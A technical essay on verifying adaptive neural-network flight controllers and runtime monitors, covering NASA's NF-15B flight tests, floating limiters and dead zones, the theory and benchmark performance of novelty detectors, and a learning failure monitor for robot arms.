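### Blocking damage or learning from it

The network was meant to handle failures like the two in the simulation. From frame 100 on, the data came from a damaged aircraft, and the network could adapt only by learning from them. A filter that blocked all novel data would also have kept the network from adapting.

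In the simulation, the failure data reached the network, and its learning settled. A strict filter would have blocked that data, and the network would have kept its corrections for an intact aircraft. If the two ailerons contribute equally to roll and half of one is lost, about three-quarters of the effect remains. A controller that still assumed the full effect would command a roll of 20 degrees per second and initially get about 15. The stability monitors would have stayed flat because the network would not have been learning.

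The same problem arises if designers use the Confidence Tool to switch learning off, because its error bars are widest just after damage, when the network has the most to learn.

Admitting all novel data is no better, because the network would also learn from failed sensors. The detector cannot tell a failed sensor from damage to the aircraft, so the system needs other evidence to distinguish them. For example, if all three of an aircraft's gyroscopes show a weaker response, the aircraft has probably changed, but if only one does, that gyroscope has probably failed.

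Ordinary data can also cause improper learning. Jacklin and colleagues describe a case in which the controller works so well that its commands hardly change, but sensor noise makes the aircraft appear to keep moving. The learning algorithm then fits tiny changes in the commands to random noise, and tends to estimate that the controls have no effect. None of these data need look unusual, so a novelty detector would let them all through. Engineers can stop learning at such times or add small deliberate movements to the commands to produce useful data, but Jacklin and colleagues warn that such fixes are very hard to verify.

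*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2006), from the West Virginia team, proposed a partial solution to the problem of damage. It used both the duration and the degree of novelty to separate transients, such as bursts of sensor noise, from lasting failures. The filter keeps transients out of the network and lets it learn from failures. The detector must therefore judge whether unfamiliar data will stay unfamiliar.

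The team acknowledged that it may not be clear that a disturbance is transient until some time has passed, and that its true effect may emerge only after the network has trained on it. But the system has to respond to extreme changes as quickly as possible. They therefore argued for monitoring on several time scales, with immediate checks on the learning and a buffer of recent data that can be checked for signs of lasting failure.

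Suppose the filter adds up the amount by which each frame exceeds the novelty threshold, and declares a lasting failure when the total reaches 2. A severe failure that exceeds the threshold by 0.4 per frame takes 5 frames, or a quarter of a second, to be declared. One that exceeds it by 0.1 takes 20 frames, or a second, and one that exceeds it by 0.01 takes 10 seconds. Adding up the excess therefore makes the filter respond faster to severe damage than to mild damage.

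If the network then takes 2.5 seconds to learn, as long as the monitors took to settle after the stabilator stuck, a one-second wait makes the total 3.5 seconds. During that time the aircraft flies with corrections meant for an undamaged one, and the wait uses up a good part of the few seconds available for learning. The system could store the blocked frames and train on them all at once after the decision, which would shorten the learning but not the wait. A lower limit shortens the wait but lets more transients through.

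The buffer also affects which of the other checks work. According to the 2006 paper, stability monitors suit a network that trains on one new data point in every control cycle, because the monitors react to rapid changes. The team found that they would not be effective when the network trains on data from a buffer, and used the validity index instead.

Even a perfectly chosen time limit only separates brief disturbances from lasting ones, and a sensor fault can last as long as an aileron fault. On the X-15-3, an arcing motor disturbed the electronics for almost three minutes. A filter that waited one second, or even ten, would have classed that noise as a lasting failure and let the controller learn from it.

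## The F-15 flight tests: limits on learning and a switch back to ordinary control

NASA's second-generation F-15 controller, which began flight tests in 2006, used a network that learned from large errors whatever their cause, without trying to distinguish a damaged aircraft from a failed sensor. NASA put limits around the network to keep wrong learning from harming the aircraft.

The test aircraft was an NF-15B, a preproduction F-15 with two canards made from F-18 tail surfaces and no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes warn in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that the aircraft does not represent production F-15s.

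### Learning from tracking errors

When the pilot moved the stick, a reference model calculated how an aircraft with good handling would respond. The controller then ran a simplified model of the F-15 backwards to find the control surface movements that would produce this response, a technique called dynamic inversion. If one degree of stabilator gave a pitch acceleration of 2 degrees per second squared, an acceleration of 10 would need 5 degrees. Ordinary feedback corrected the small errors that remained. After a serious failure the errors would be larger, and the network was meant to add a further correction.

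The F-15 tests used sigma-pi networks, named after the Greek letters for sums and products. Each network multiplied its inputs by weights and added the results. Roll, pitch and yaw had separate networks, with six, seven and ten inputs respectively. Each network also received some information about the other axes so that it could learn to cancel effects such as the roll that a pitch command causes on a damaged aircraft.

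Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues stress that this design needs no information about the nature or extent of a failure. Eighty times a second, it changes each weight *W* by

−*G* (*U* *B* + *L* |*U*| *W*) Δ*t*

where *U* is a signal built from the tracking error (the gap between the reference model's response and the aircraft's), *B* is the input that goes with the weight, *G* is the learning rate and Δ*t* is 0.0125 seconds. The controller subtracts the network's output from its own command, so a negative weight on a positive input strengthens the command.

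The term with *L* is a damping term. Suppose *G*, *U* and *B* all stay at 1. Without damping, the weight falls by 1 every second for as long as the error lasts, reaching −60 after a minute. With *L* at 0.5, the two terms cancel at −2, so the weight goes no further. A larger error would move the weight toward −2 faster, but not past it. Damping cannot stop the network from learning from a frozen gyroscope, but it limits how large the wrong correction becomes.

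### The limits around the network

NASA added dead zones, which keep the network from learning when the error is small. Engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with a healthy aircraft and set each dead zone at 120% of the largest error they recorded. If that error was 10, the network would not learn from errors below 12. The dead zones blocked ordinary data to keep the network from fitting noise in uneventful flight, whereas the filter proposed for the first-generation network blocked unusual data. NASA also capped each weight, limiting one important pitch weight to between -0.5 and 0.5.

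Other protections acted on the aircraft and on the network's commands. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, list the flight envelopes within which the network could operate. If any quantity went outside its range, the aircraft returned to its conventional control software. These are some of the limits:

| Quantity | Narrower envelope | Wider envelope |
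|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4 to 12 degrees | −4 to 12 degrees |
| Bank angle | 90 degrees either way | 180 degrees either way |
| Roll rate | 75 degrees per second | 300 degrees per second |
| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Speed | Mach 0.55 to 0.95 | Mach 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 feet | 15,000 to 35,000 feet |

This monitor was too slow for the failure that worried NASA most, a hardover, in which a faulty command rapidly drives a control surface to an extreme and holds it there. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

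The remedy was the floating limiter, which monitors the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It places a window around the current command. The command can change at any speed inside the window, which slowly follows it. The limiter therefore allows a large but gradual change, such as rebalancing the aircraft after a failure. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter holds it there, stops the network's learning and starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge when the timer runs out, the aircraft returns to conventional control. A fixed outer range catches commands that gradually move too far.

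In one of the pitch settings, the limiter's window extended 52 degrees per second squared either side and could drift by 90 degrees per second squared each second, and its timer was set to a tenth of a second. If a fault drove the network's command from zero to 200, the limiter would let through 52 at once and 61 by the time it disengaged the network. In the simulated pitch hardover, the limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g.

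The limiter came from West Virginia University, where Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues first considered 36 signals for the monitor to watch (*Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, 2004). They found that any of the 36 could be the first to reveal a problem, but cut the number to six to make the monitor easier to validate. They noted that tighter settings could make up for the slower detection but would cause more false alarms. The timer was meant to prevent needless disengagements.

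### One processor without a backup

NASA ran the network on a single research computer to keep the hardware and software simple, although flight-critical functions normally run on redundant computers. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* shows that the control laws and safety limits ran in the aircraft's four-channel flight control system and met the strictest software standard, while the adaptive software ran outside that system and met a lower one. Either a broken processor or a badly trained network could send the aircraft a bad command, and the limiter handled the command the same way regardless of its source.

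This meant NASA could test the effects of a hardover instead of having to show that the network would never learn something wrong. Engineers simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting the hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They generally did not fly a test condition if any run loaded the structure beyond 80% of its design limit. With the left stabilator stuck, a hardover produced 8.5 g without the limiter and about 2.5 g with it. The project pilots also required that no disengagement disturb the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

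The evidence is good for hardovers but weaker for other bad commands. A command that swings back and forth within the window never starts the timer, and a learning controller can produce oscillations, as happened on the X-15. The limiter's settings also depended on the type and size of the failure, which NASA knew because it had programmed the failure. The type and size of real damage would not be known in advance, so an operational limiter would need settings that work for every kind of damage.

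NASA had also wanted a more direct monitor, an onboard model to calculate structural loads, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues later concluded in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the model had not been accurate enough anyway.

### Two pilots and a stuck stabilator

To simulate damage, the flight control computers froze the left stabilator at its normal position for level flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Moving the stick forwards or backwards then produced half the usual pitching effect and made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched. NASA did not test larger offsets, because the jolt on returning to conventional control would have been too great.

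Two test pilots flew the aircraft in formation with another at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, first with no failure, then with the failure alone, and then with the failure and adaptation. They deliberately moved out of position and corrected back, more aggressively each time. They graded the task on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best, grades below 4 count as Level 1, and 7 falls into Level 3. The project's aim was to improve handling by a whole level. With no failure, both pilots gave the precise part of the task (holding position) a 2. The other grades were:

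| Stabilator position | Pilot | Failure, no adaptation | Failure with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Normal | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

In the 2-degree case, Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish with adaptation. Measurements confirmed that it responded to the stick more quickly, and the unwanted roll from a pitch command fell by about 30% near the frequency at which the aircraft naturally pitches. Pilot B gave grades of 7 because of pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In this kind of oscillation, the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and enlarge it instead of stopping it.

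The pilots also tracked a turning F-18 through a gunsight at 3 g, again with mixed results. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, pilot A's grade for moving the sight onto the target improved from 5 to 3, but pilot B's separate rating for oscillation in pitch worsened from 2 to 5. Bomben and colleagues judged that adaptation reduced the coupling between axes somewhat but made the aircraft much more prone to oscillation in pitch.

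### Why adaptation did not help more

Part of the difficulty was that the pilots adapted too. Pilot A's first attempt with the stuck stabilator earned a 5, and the pilot described a "real huge" tendency to oscillate. A fault in a flight control channel ended that flight before the team could switch on the network. By the next attempt the pilot had more practice, and the same failure earned a 3. Adaptation improved the handling by a level compared with the first grade, but made no difference compared with the second. Bomben and colleagues suggested using guest pilots who would face the severe failures without practising on mild ones.

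The pilots had also begun, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally so that the aircraft would pitch without rolling. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes point out that this correlates pitch and roll in the data and could affect which weights the network changes.

The researchers traced the roll oscillation by freezing the weights from each flight in a mathematical model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. In the 2-degree case, the main cause was a pitch weight that fed roll information into the pitch command. Setting it to zero made the roll response look normal again, but brought back some of the unwanted pitching that the weight had suppressed. Changing a weight in the roll network from -0.15 to its limit of -0.50 also restored the roll response, with no apparent drawback. The network had not made this change itself because its learning rule had a dead zone, which ignored errors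 below a threshold, and every error reaching that weight was below the threshold even during the oscillation.

The dead zone, meant to protect against wrong learning, had stopped the network from correcting a mistake it had already made. In the learning rule, an error of zero leaves the weight unchanged, and the dead zone set the errors that would have corrected the weight to zero. Burken, Hanson and colleagues add in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that dead zones measured on a healthy aircraft may not suit a damaged one. Each of the 23 inputs had its own dead zone. In the roll network, one removed almost all the data while another let almost all of it through, so the weights learned out of step with each other.

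Burken and colleagues also found a more basic flaw. One of the network's inputs came from the controller's own feedback, which depended on the same tracking error that drove the learning. The input and the error usually had the same sign, so the input's weight tended to grow in only one direction. The separate research computer made this worse by adding a delay of four or five cycles, or 50 to 63 milliseconds. The delay made the aircraft lag behind the reference model after each stick movement, and learning could not remove that error. The weight therefore kept growing, which raised the gain and could start an oscillation. The oscillation increased the error, which made the weight grow even faster. NASA had used large dead zones and caps partly to limit this growth.

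The design came with a proof that the tracking errors and weights would stay bounded. The proof does not rule out an oscillation of fixed size, which can make it hard for a pilot to hold formation.

NASA's improved network, Gen2a, dropped the troublesome input and used one dead zone per axis. The roll network now ignored only errors below 2 degrees per second. It learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres, and each weight shrank slightly at every update, so unneeded weights faded away. With the stabilator stuck at its normal position, the average grade for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original network and 3 with Gen2a. In a series of banked turns, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with Gen2a. Burken and colleagues caution that the grades are too few to be definitive.

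### An aircraft with less stability

The network did better when NASA made the aircraft less stable. The canards normally moved with the angle of attack, which left the aircraft close to neutral stability. Engineers could make the aircraft progressively less stable, while leaving both stabilators working, by changing the multiplier on that movement from 1 to negative values.

Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how far the controller's gain could fall before control became unstable. Converted from decibels to percentages, the results are:

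| Canard multiplier | Tolerable loss of gain, no adaptation | Tolerable loss of gain, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown |

Adaptation preserved most of the margin as the failure grew. This result is easier to interpret than the pilots' grades because it does not depend on how well a pilot has learned to compensate. The network was also better matched to the problem, which affected mainly one axis and mostly required more gain.

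When the pilot repeated a test that moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, however, the weights kept changing and one reached its cap. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but its margin against too much gain shrank. Bosworth warned that further growth in the weights could eventually set off vibrations in the airframe. The learning rule contained no measure of stability, so it would respond to the shrinking margin only once oscillations had begun. The cap was useful here, although it may also have kept the network from fully restoring the pitch response in the stuck-stabilator tests.

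### False alarms and what the switch back assumed

Bomben and colleagues report that the floating limiter caused no nuisance disengagements in normal flying but disengaged the network a few times when pilots flew aggressively. They give no rate per flight hour. In the simulated hardover tests, the limiter sometimes tripped within a few cycles of the network engaging, mostly with the largest failures. Larson and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the scripted stick movements with recorded ones from real pilots, who could compensate for the aircraft's behaviour. That was reasonable for clearing a test flight, but it means the low number of false alarms depended partly on how people flew.

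False alarms did little harm in these tests because switching back to conventional control gave the pilot a healthy F-15 with a proven controller. In Napolitano and colleagues' design, the switch also removed the simulated failure. Bomben and colleagues likewise describe the fallback as the baseline aircraft, and they found the disturbance from disengaging benign. If a stabilator had really jammed, switching back would have restored the proven controller but left the stabilator jammed.

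This would probably have been tolerable for the failures that NASA flew, since both pilots could hold formation without adaptation. It becomes more dangerous as the damage grows and the aircraft depends more on what the network has learned. With the canard multiplier at −1.5, losing the network's correction would cut the tolerable loss of gain from 44% to 18%. An alarm during aggressive flying could come just when a pilot was struggling with a damaged aircraft.

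The flight tests support the claim that the limiter could contain a bad command from the network, at least for hardovers and on an otherwise sound aircraft. They give weaker support to the claim that learning improved the aircraft enough to justify the risk, because the result depended on the failure, the pilot and the version of the network. A certifier could accept the first claim without the second, but an airline would have no reason to install a network that was harmless but not useful. If the network was the only thing keeping a damaged aircraft controllable, switching it off would not be a safe response to an alarm.

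NASA's next experiments, on an F/A-18, used much simpler adaptive controllers, partly because verification had become the main obstacle. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues describe a controller with essentially one adjustable number for pitch and one for roll. In piloted simulation, even this controller could keep adapting until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft became unstable. This happened when the pilot gave rapid commands or when the simulated damage was of a kind that the adjustable number could not represent. The team added a damping term and slowed the learning during large motions.

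## How good novelty detectors are, and what their errors do to a safety claim

NASA's limiter on the F-15 acted on the network's commands, so it did not matter which data had produced a bad command. A designer who wants to keep bad data out of the learning needs a detector, and a certifier will ask how many dangerous inputs it misses and how many harmless ones it rejects.

### What a detector can learn from normal data

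In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues gave the question a mathematical form. During training, an algorithm sees examples from one source, the familiar one. In service, the inputs come from a mixture of that source and a second one that the algorithm has never seen, and the detector has to tell which source produced each input. Its risk is the probability of getting this wrong:

risk = (1 − α) × false alarm rate + α × miss rate

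where α is the share of inputs from the unseen source. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, with enough familiar examples, can bring the risk as close as anyone likes to the lowest possible value. It has to manage this for every pair of sources that might occur.

When both sources can produce the same input, as with the sensor frozen at zero in level flight, no detector is always right. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can also be impossible under more favourable assumptions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved a conjecture in the 2022 paper by showing that detection can be impossible even when the two sources never produce the same input.

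Novelty detection is difficult because any finite set of recordings fits infinitely many familiar sources. If normal flight has produced readings of 0 and 4, a reading of 2 may be a normal value that has not come up yet or a sign of a failure, and there is no way to tell which from the recordings. Ordinary classification is easier in this respect, because enough examples always suffice if the family of possible rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the family is. A finite VC dimension is not enough for novelty detection, as Garov and Chaudhuri show with a counterexample whose VC dimension is 1.

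Detection becomes learnable if the designer knows something about the unseen data. Suppose unfamiliar inputs always lie further than some distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a recorded example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as recordings accumulate. With τ = 1 and recordings of 0 and 4, it accepts readings from −1 to 1 and from 3 to 5. If 2 is normal, it causes a false alarm until the recordings include a value within 1 of it. Garov and Chaudhuri found that other conditions also work, such as when the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and the probability density of one of them varies smoothly.

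Even with a gap, the number of recordings needed can be enormous. Suppose normal readings span a range of 100, which a designer divides into 100 intervals of width 1. A normal reading can cause a false alarm only if no recording fell in its interval. After *n* recordings, the chance of that is at most about 100/(2.7*n*), or 0.4% after 10,000. With seven readings, as in the F-15 detector, dividing each range the same way gives 10¹⁴ cells, and the same guarantee would take at least 10¹⁶ recordings. This is a worst case, because real flight data occupy a tiny part of that space.

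These results do not show that any particular detector is bad. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the data there has helpful properties. But whether a gap exists depends on dangerous data that nobody has collected yet. A designer can assume a gap, as the West Virginia team in effect did when it set a threshold for its Support Vector Data Description sphere, but cannot establish one from normal flights.

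### Novelty and error

A perfect novelty detector would still miss some of a model's mistakes. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguish inputs unlike the training data from inputs on which the model is wrong, which they call out of the model's scope, and safety depends on catching the second kind. They tested two network designs, each trained separately on three image collections, with nine sets of unfamiliar images, for 54 cases in all. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect detector and count how many of the networks' errors it would have caught.

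When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the team had brightened or blurred the images, or altered them to fool the network. It also rejected correct answers. One network got 94% of the original images right and 80% after a first increase in brightness, so rejecting every brightened image would mostly have rejected correct answers.

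The share of a classifier's errors that a novelty detector misses depends heavily on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 100 of each, a perfect novelty detector misses 5 of the 105 errors. If only one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, which is closer to ordinary use, it misses about five of every six errors.

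Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried real monitors on a network that locates the runway in camera images during landing. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approaches for which the designers intended the system. Another compared simple properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, with those of the training images. The last looked inside the network for activity unlike that which had accompanied correct answers. On 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, the network was wrong on 20% of the images. The team expresses its results as shares of all images, which convert to these rates:

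| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Network activity | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones, so they did little better than rejecting images at random. The monitor of network activity separated correct answers from wrong ones better but caught only a fifth of the errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that an image can look valid and yield a confident answer even though the network has not picked up the features its answers normally depend on, which is a reason to look inside the network.

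Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images. With light random noise, the monitor of image properties rejected practically every image, including the 68% that the network got right. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the images, and the same monitor rejected 16% of the wrong answers and 22% of the correct ones. The team chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and better ones should perform better, but the team concludes that the monitors make systems unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

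### Miss rates on recent benchmarks

Published error rates with similar names can measure opposite errors. Most research on image detectors calls a familiar image the "positive" case, so the field's standard measure, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of novel images the detector misses when it raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for learned control policies, uses nearly the same name for the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of anomalies.

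Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, photographed food and other small objects as they fell through an industrial sorting machine, and collected 3.1 million images of 444 classes. They trained networks to recognise some of the foods and tested 22 detectors on everything else. These are the average miss rates of the best detector, GRAM, which uses activity in the network's intermediate layers:

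| Unfamiliar images | Misses at 5% false alarms | Misses at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 36% | 55% |
| Non-food objects, such as glass and stones | 20% | 37% |
| Photographs from unrelated collections | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated camera and data faults | 0.4% | 2.4% |

The detector found the images that were nothing like food and missed many that were closer to food. Surprisingly, when the familiar class was almonds, it missed 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts at a 5% false alarm rate. A widely used baseline that relies on the classifier's confidence missed 69% of the other foods. Krumpl and colleagues argue for reporting results at the stricter 1% rate because a sorting plant cannot afford to throw away 5% of its good product.

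Results on ordinary photographs vary even more. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet, the field's standard test set, that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". Every combination of detector and network they tried missed at least 51% of these images at a 5% false-alarm rate. For one strong network, they also chose the best of 21 detectors separately on each of several benchmarks. The chosen detector missed 1.2% of a set of plant images, 17% of a widely used set that experts had cleaned, and 65% of the new set.

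The new set is hard by construction because it consists of images that had already misled people. But choosing the best detector for each set after seeing the results makes the rates look better than a designer could expect, since a designer has to choose before knowing what will turn up. In another test, the team compared each image with a list of names of things outside the 1,000 classes. The best network missed 51% when a language model had generated the list, and 6% when the list named the objects actually in the images. The network could therefore separate the images well if somebody knew in advance what the novelties would be.

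With 655 images, the standard error of a miss rate is at most 1/(2√655), or about 2 percentage points, so sampling error should change the figures by no more than 4 points. The difference between benchmarks is more than ten times that.

These rates are per image, but a safety claim is usually per hour. At 20 images a second, a 5% false alarm rate means 3,600 false alarms an hour. A designer can reduce this by raising an alarm only after several suspicious images in a row. Requiring six would bring the false alarm rate below one in 100 hours if images were independent, but consecutive images of the same scene are nearly identical, and whatever makes one look novel will usually affect the next.

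### A robot monitor that keeps learning

Detectors also go out of date, because both the conditions and the system they watch change. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their monitor uses the model's internal activity and the time elapsed to score the risk that the current run will fail, rather than looking for novelty as such. It raises an alarm if the highest score so far exceeds a threshold.

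The monitor is a small network, and only its last layer, with 130 weights, keeps learning. After each run, the monitor receives the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for success) and computes new weights θ that minimise, in simplified form,

Σ (outcome − score)² + *a*‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ are the weights from before deployment. The second term holds the weights near their starting values until there is enough evidence to move them. With a single weight that starts at 0.2, an input of 1 and *a* = 10, one failed run moves the weight to 0.27 and ten failed runs move it to 0.6.

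The team adjusts the threshold separately, and only after successful runs, since only these can contain a false alarm. Each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold stays steady on average when one successful run in ten causes an alarm. When the team also adjusted the threshold after failures, correct alarms raised it, and the monitor caught only 29% of failing runs in one set of tests instead of 94%.

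The team tested this in simulation against a frozen monitor whose weights never changed, although its threshold moved in the same way. After 200 normal runs, conditions changed every 60 runs without notice. The light dimmed, objects changed colour, the camera shifted, or the robot's gripper or movements weakened. These are the results for the first 20 runs after each change:

| Test suite | Failures caught, learning | Failures caught, frozen | False alarms, learning | False alarms, frozen |
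|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks | 78.7% | 63.6% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 87.1% | 61.6% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| Published set of disturbances | 94.5% | 91.8% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Design tasks, new starting scenes | 89.6% | 44.0% | 11.7% | 10.8% |
| Design tasks, retrained robot model | 95.4% | 70.4% | 10.8% | 12.1% |

(The design tasks are those on which the team had developed its monitor.)

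The learning monitor caught 79% to 95% of failing runs and the frozen one 44% to 92%, at about the same false alarm rate. This comparison was exploratory and included alarms raised at the very end of a run. Every failing run in the simulation lasted until the time limit, while successful runs ended earlier, so a plain timer would have caught every failure on the design tasks with 10% false alarms. The learning monitor's last layer receives the elapsed time as an input, so some of its lead may come from learning that long runs fail.

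Jadhav and colleagues also did a count that included only alarms raised before the shortest successful run of the same task had ended. By this count, the learning monitor caught 48% of failures on the ten long tasks, and the frozen monitor caught 39%. Even these alarms may come after the robot has dropped something. The team's main measure uses the same cut-off and is the chance that a failing run scores higher than a successful run of the same task. Learning raised this chance by 0.02 to 0.05 on four suites, for example from 0.71 to 0.74 on the long tasks, and made no clear difference on the suite with the retrained robot model.

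When light and objects changed together, the learning monitor's false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%, compared with 14% to 28% for the frozen monitor. The learning monitor also did slightly worse when nothing changed, because the updates added noise to a monitor that already fitted the conditions.

For real robots, the team replayed 434 recorded runs under four different models, with an unannounced switch to another task or a new version of the model. Before the switch, the frozen monitor ranked failures better than the learning monitor, scoring 0.62 to the learning monitor's 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. After the switch, the frozen monitor was barely better than chance at 0.54, while the learning monitor reached 0.66. There were too few runs to set a threshold for 10% false alarms, so there is no false alarm rate for the real robots.

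Returning the robot monitor's last layer to its original weights after each change made the ranking worse on all five suites, even when the resets came at exactly the right moments. Partial resets had helped Lim and colleagues' image classifiers, but those trained on their own predictions. The robot monitor learned from true outcomes, so a reset mostly discarded good information.

### Who verifies a monitor that learns

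A monitor provides evidence about a component that nobody could fully verify. If the monitor also learns, its own behaviour after release needs evidence too. Jadhav and colleagues' rule for moving the threshold provides some, because it comes with a proof that, after *N* successful runs, the overall false alarm rate lies within 21/*N* of the target, whatever the learning layer does. After 1,000 successes, that means between about 8% and 12%. After 60, the rate is only guaranteed to be within 35 percentage points of the target, which is loose enough to allow the bursts of false alarms that the team saw when two conditions changed at once.

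The proof limits only false alarms. A monitor that raised alarms at random on a tenth of all runs would meet that limit and would miss 90% of failures. No comparable result limits missed failures, which usually matter more for safety.

A monitor needs data from failed runs to learn about its misses. The simulated tests provided plenty, with 12% to 81% of runs failing depending on the conditions, but an aircraft would not. The recorded outcomes also have to be correct. When the team reversed a fifth of them, the ranking score fell on every suite, and by 0.036 on the real runs. Losing half of the outcomes, which could happen if alarms stop runs before anyone sees how they end, lowered the score by 0.060 on the real runs but had little effect in simulation.

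Monitoring a model's inputs cannot replace checking its outcomes. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) point out in *MLDemon* that the right answers can change while the inputs look the same. If a website changes its rules, for example, the same posts call for different verdicts, and a monitor of the posts has nothing to detect. *MLDemon* compares two ways of deciding when to ask a human expert to check a deployed model. If the system asks only after an input monitor raises an alarm, it has no useful worst-case guarantee, however slowly the world changes. If it asks at regular intervals, the combined loss from the expert's time and wrong accuracy estimates shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the rate of change, so it is about a tenth as large in a world that changes 10,000 times more slowly. No other policy has a substantially better worst case.

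So a learning monitor needs scheduled checks against known outcomes, including staged failures. A designer could also keep the original monitor running alongside the learning one and act on an alarm from either. The pair can never miss more than the original alone, whatever the other one learns, so evidence about the original's miss rate still sets an upper limit for the pair. However, the false alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two, or about 20% with the robot monitors' settings. Han and colleagues' forecasting tests also support keeping a frozen copy, since a detector that watched the adapting model missed every change.

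### From detector errors to a failure rate

What an error costs depends on the rest of the system. Take an invented vehicle that learns in service. About once in 10,000 hours it meets a dangerous novelty, meaning unfamiliar data that would teach it something harmful. A detector watches for such data, and any alarm switches the vehicle to a fallback. The rate of failures per hour is

failure rate = *p*·*m*·*c* + *p*·(1 − *m*)·*b* + *a*·*b*′

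The first term covers novelties the detector misses, the second covers novelties it catches but the fallback fails to handle, and the last covers false alarms in which the fallback itself causes a failure.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Dangerous novelties per hour | 10⁻⁴ |
| *m* | Chance that the detector misses one | 0.05 |
| *c* | Chance that a miss ends in failure | 1 |
| *b* | Chance that the fallback fails when the vehicle needs it | 10⁻⁴ |
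| *a* | False alarms per hour | 0.01 |
| *b*′ | Chance that an unneeded fallback causes a failure | 10⁻⁶ |

With *c* = 1, the detector is the vehicle's only defence against wrong learning. Suppose the designers then add a limit like the one on the F-15, and it contains all but one in a thousand of the bad updates, so *c* = 10⁻³. Suppose they also make the detector more sensitive, which halves the misses but causes ten times as many false alarms.

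| Design | Missed novelties | Fallback fails when needed | Unneeded fallback | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| With a limit | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| With a limit and a more sensitive detector | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

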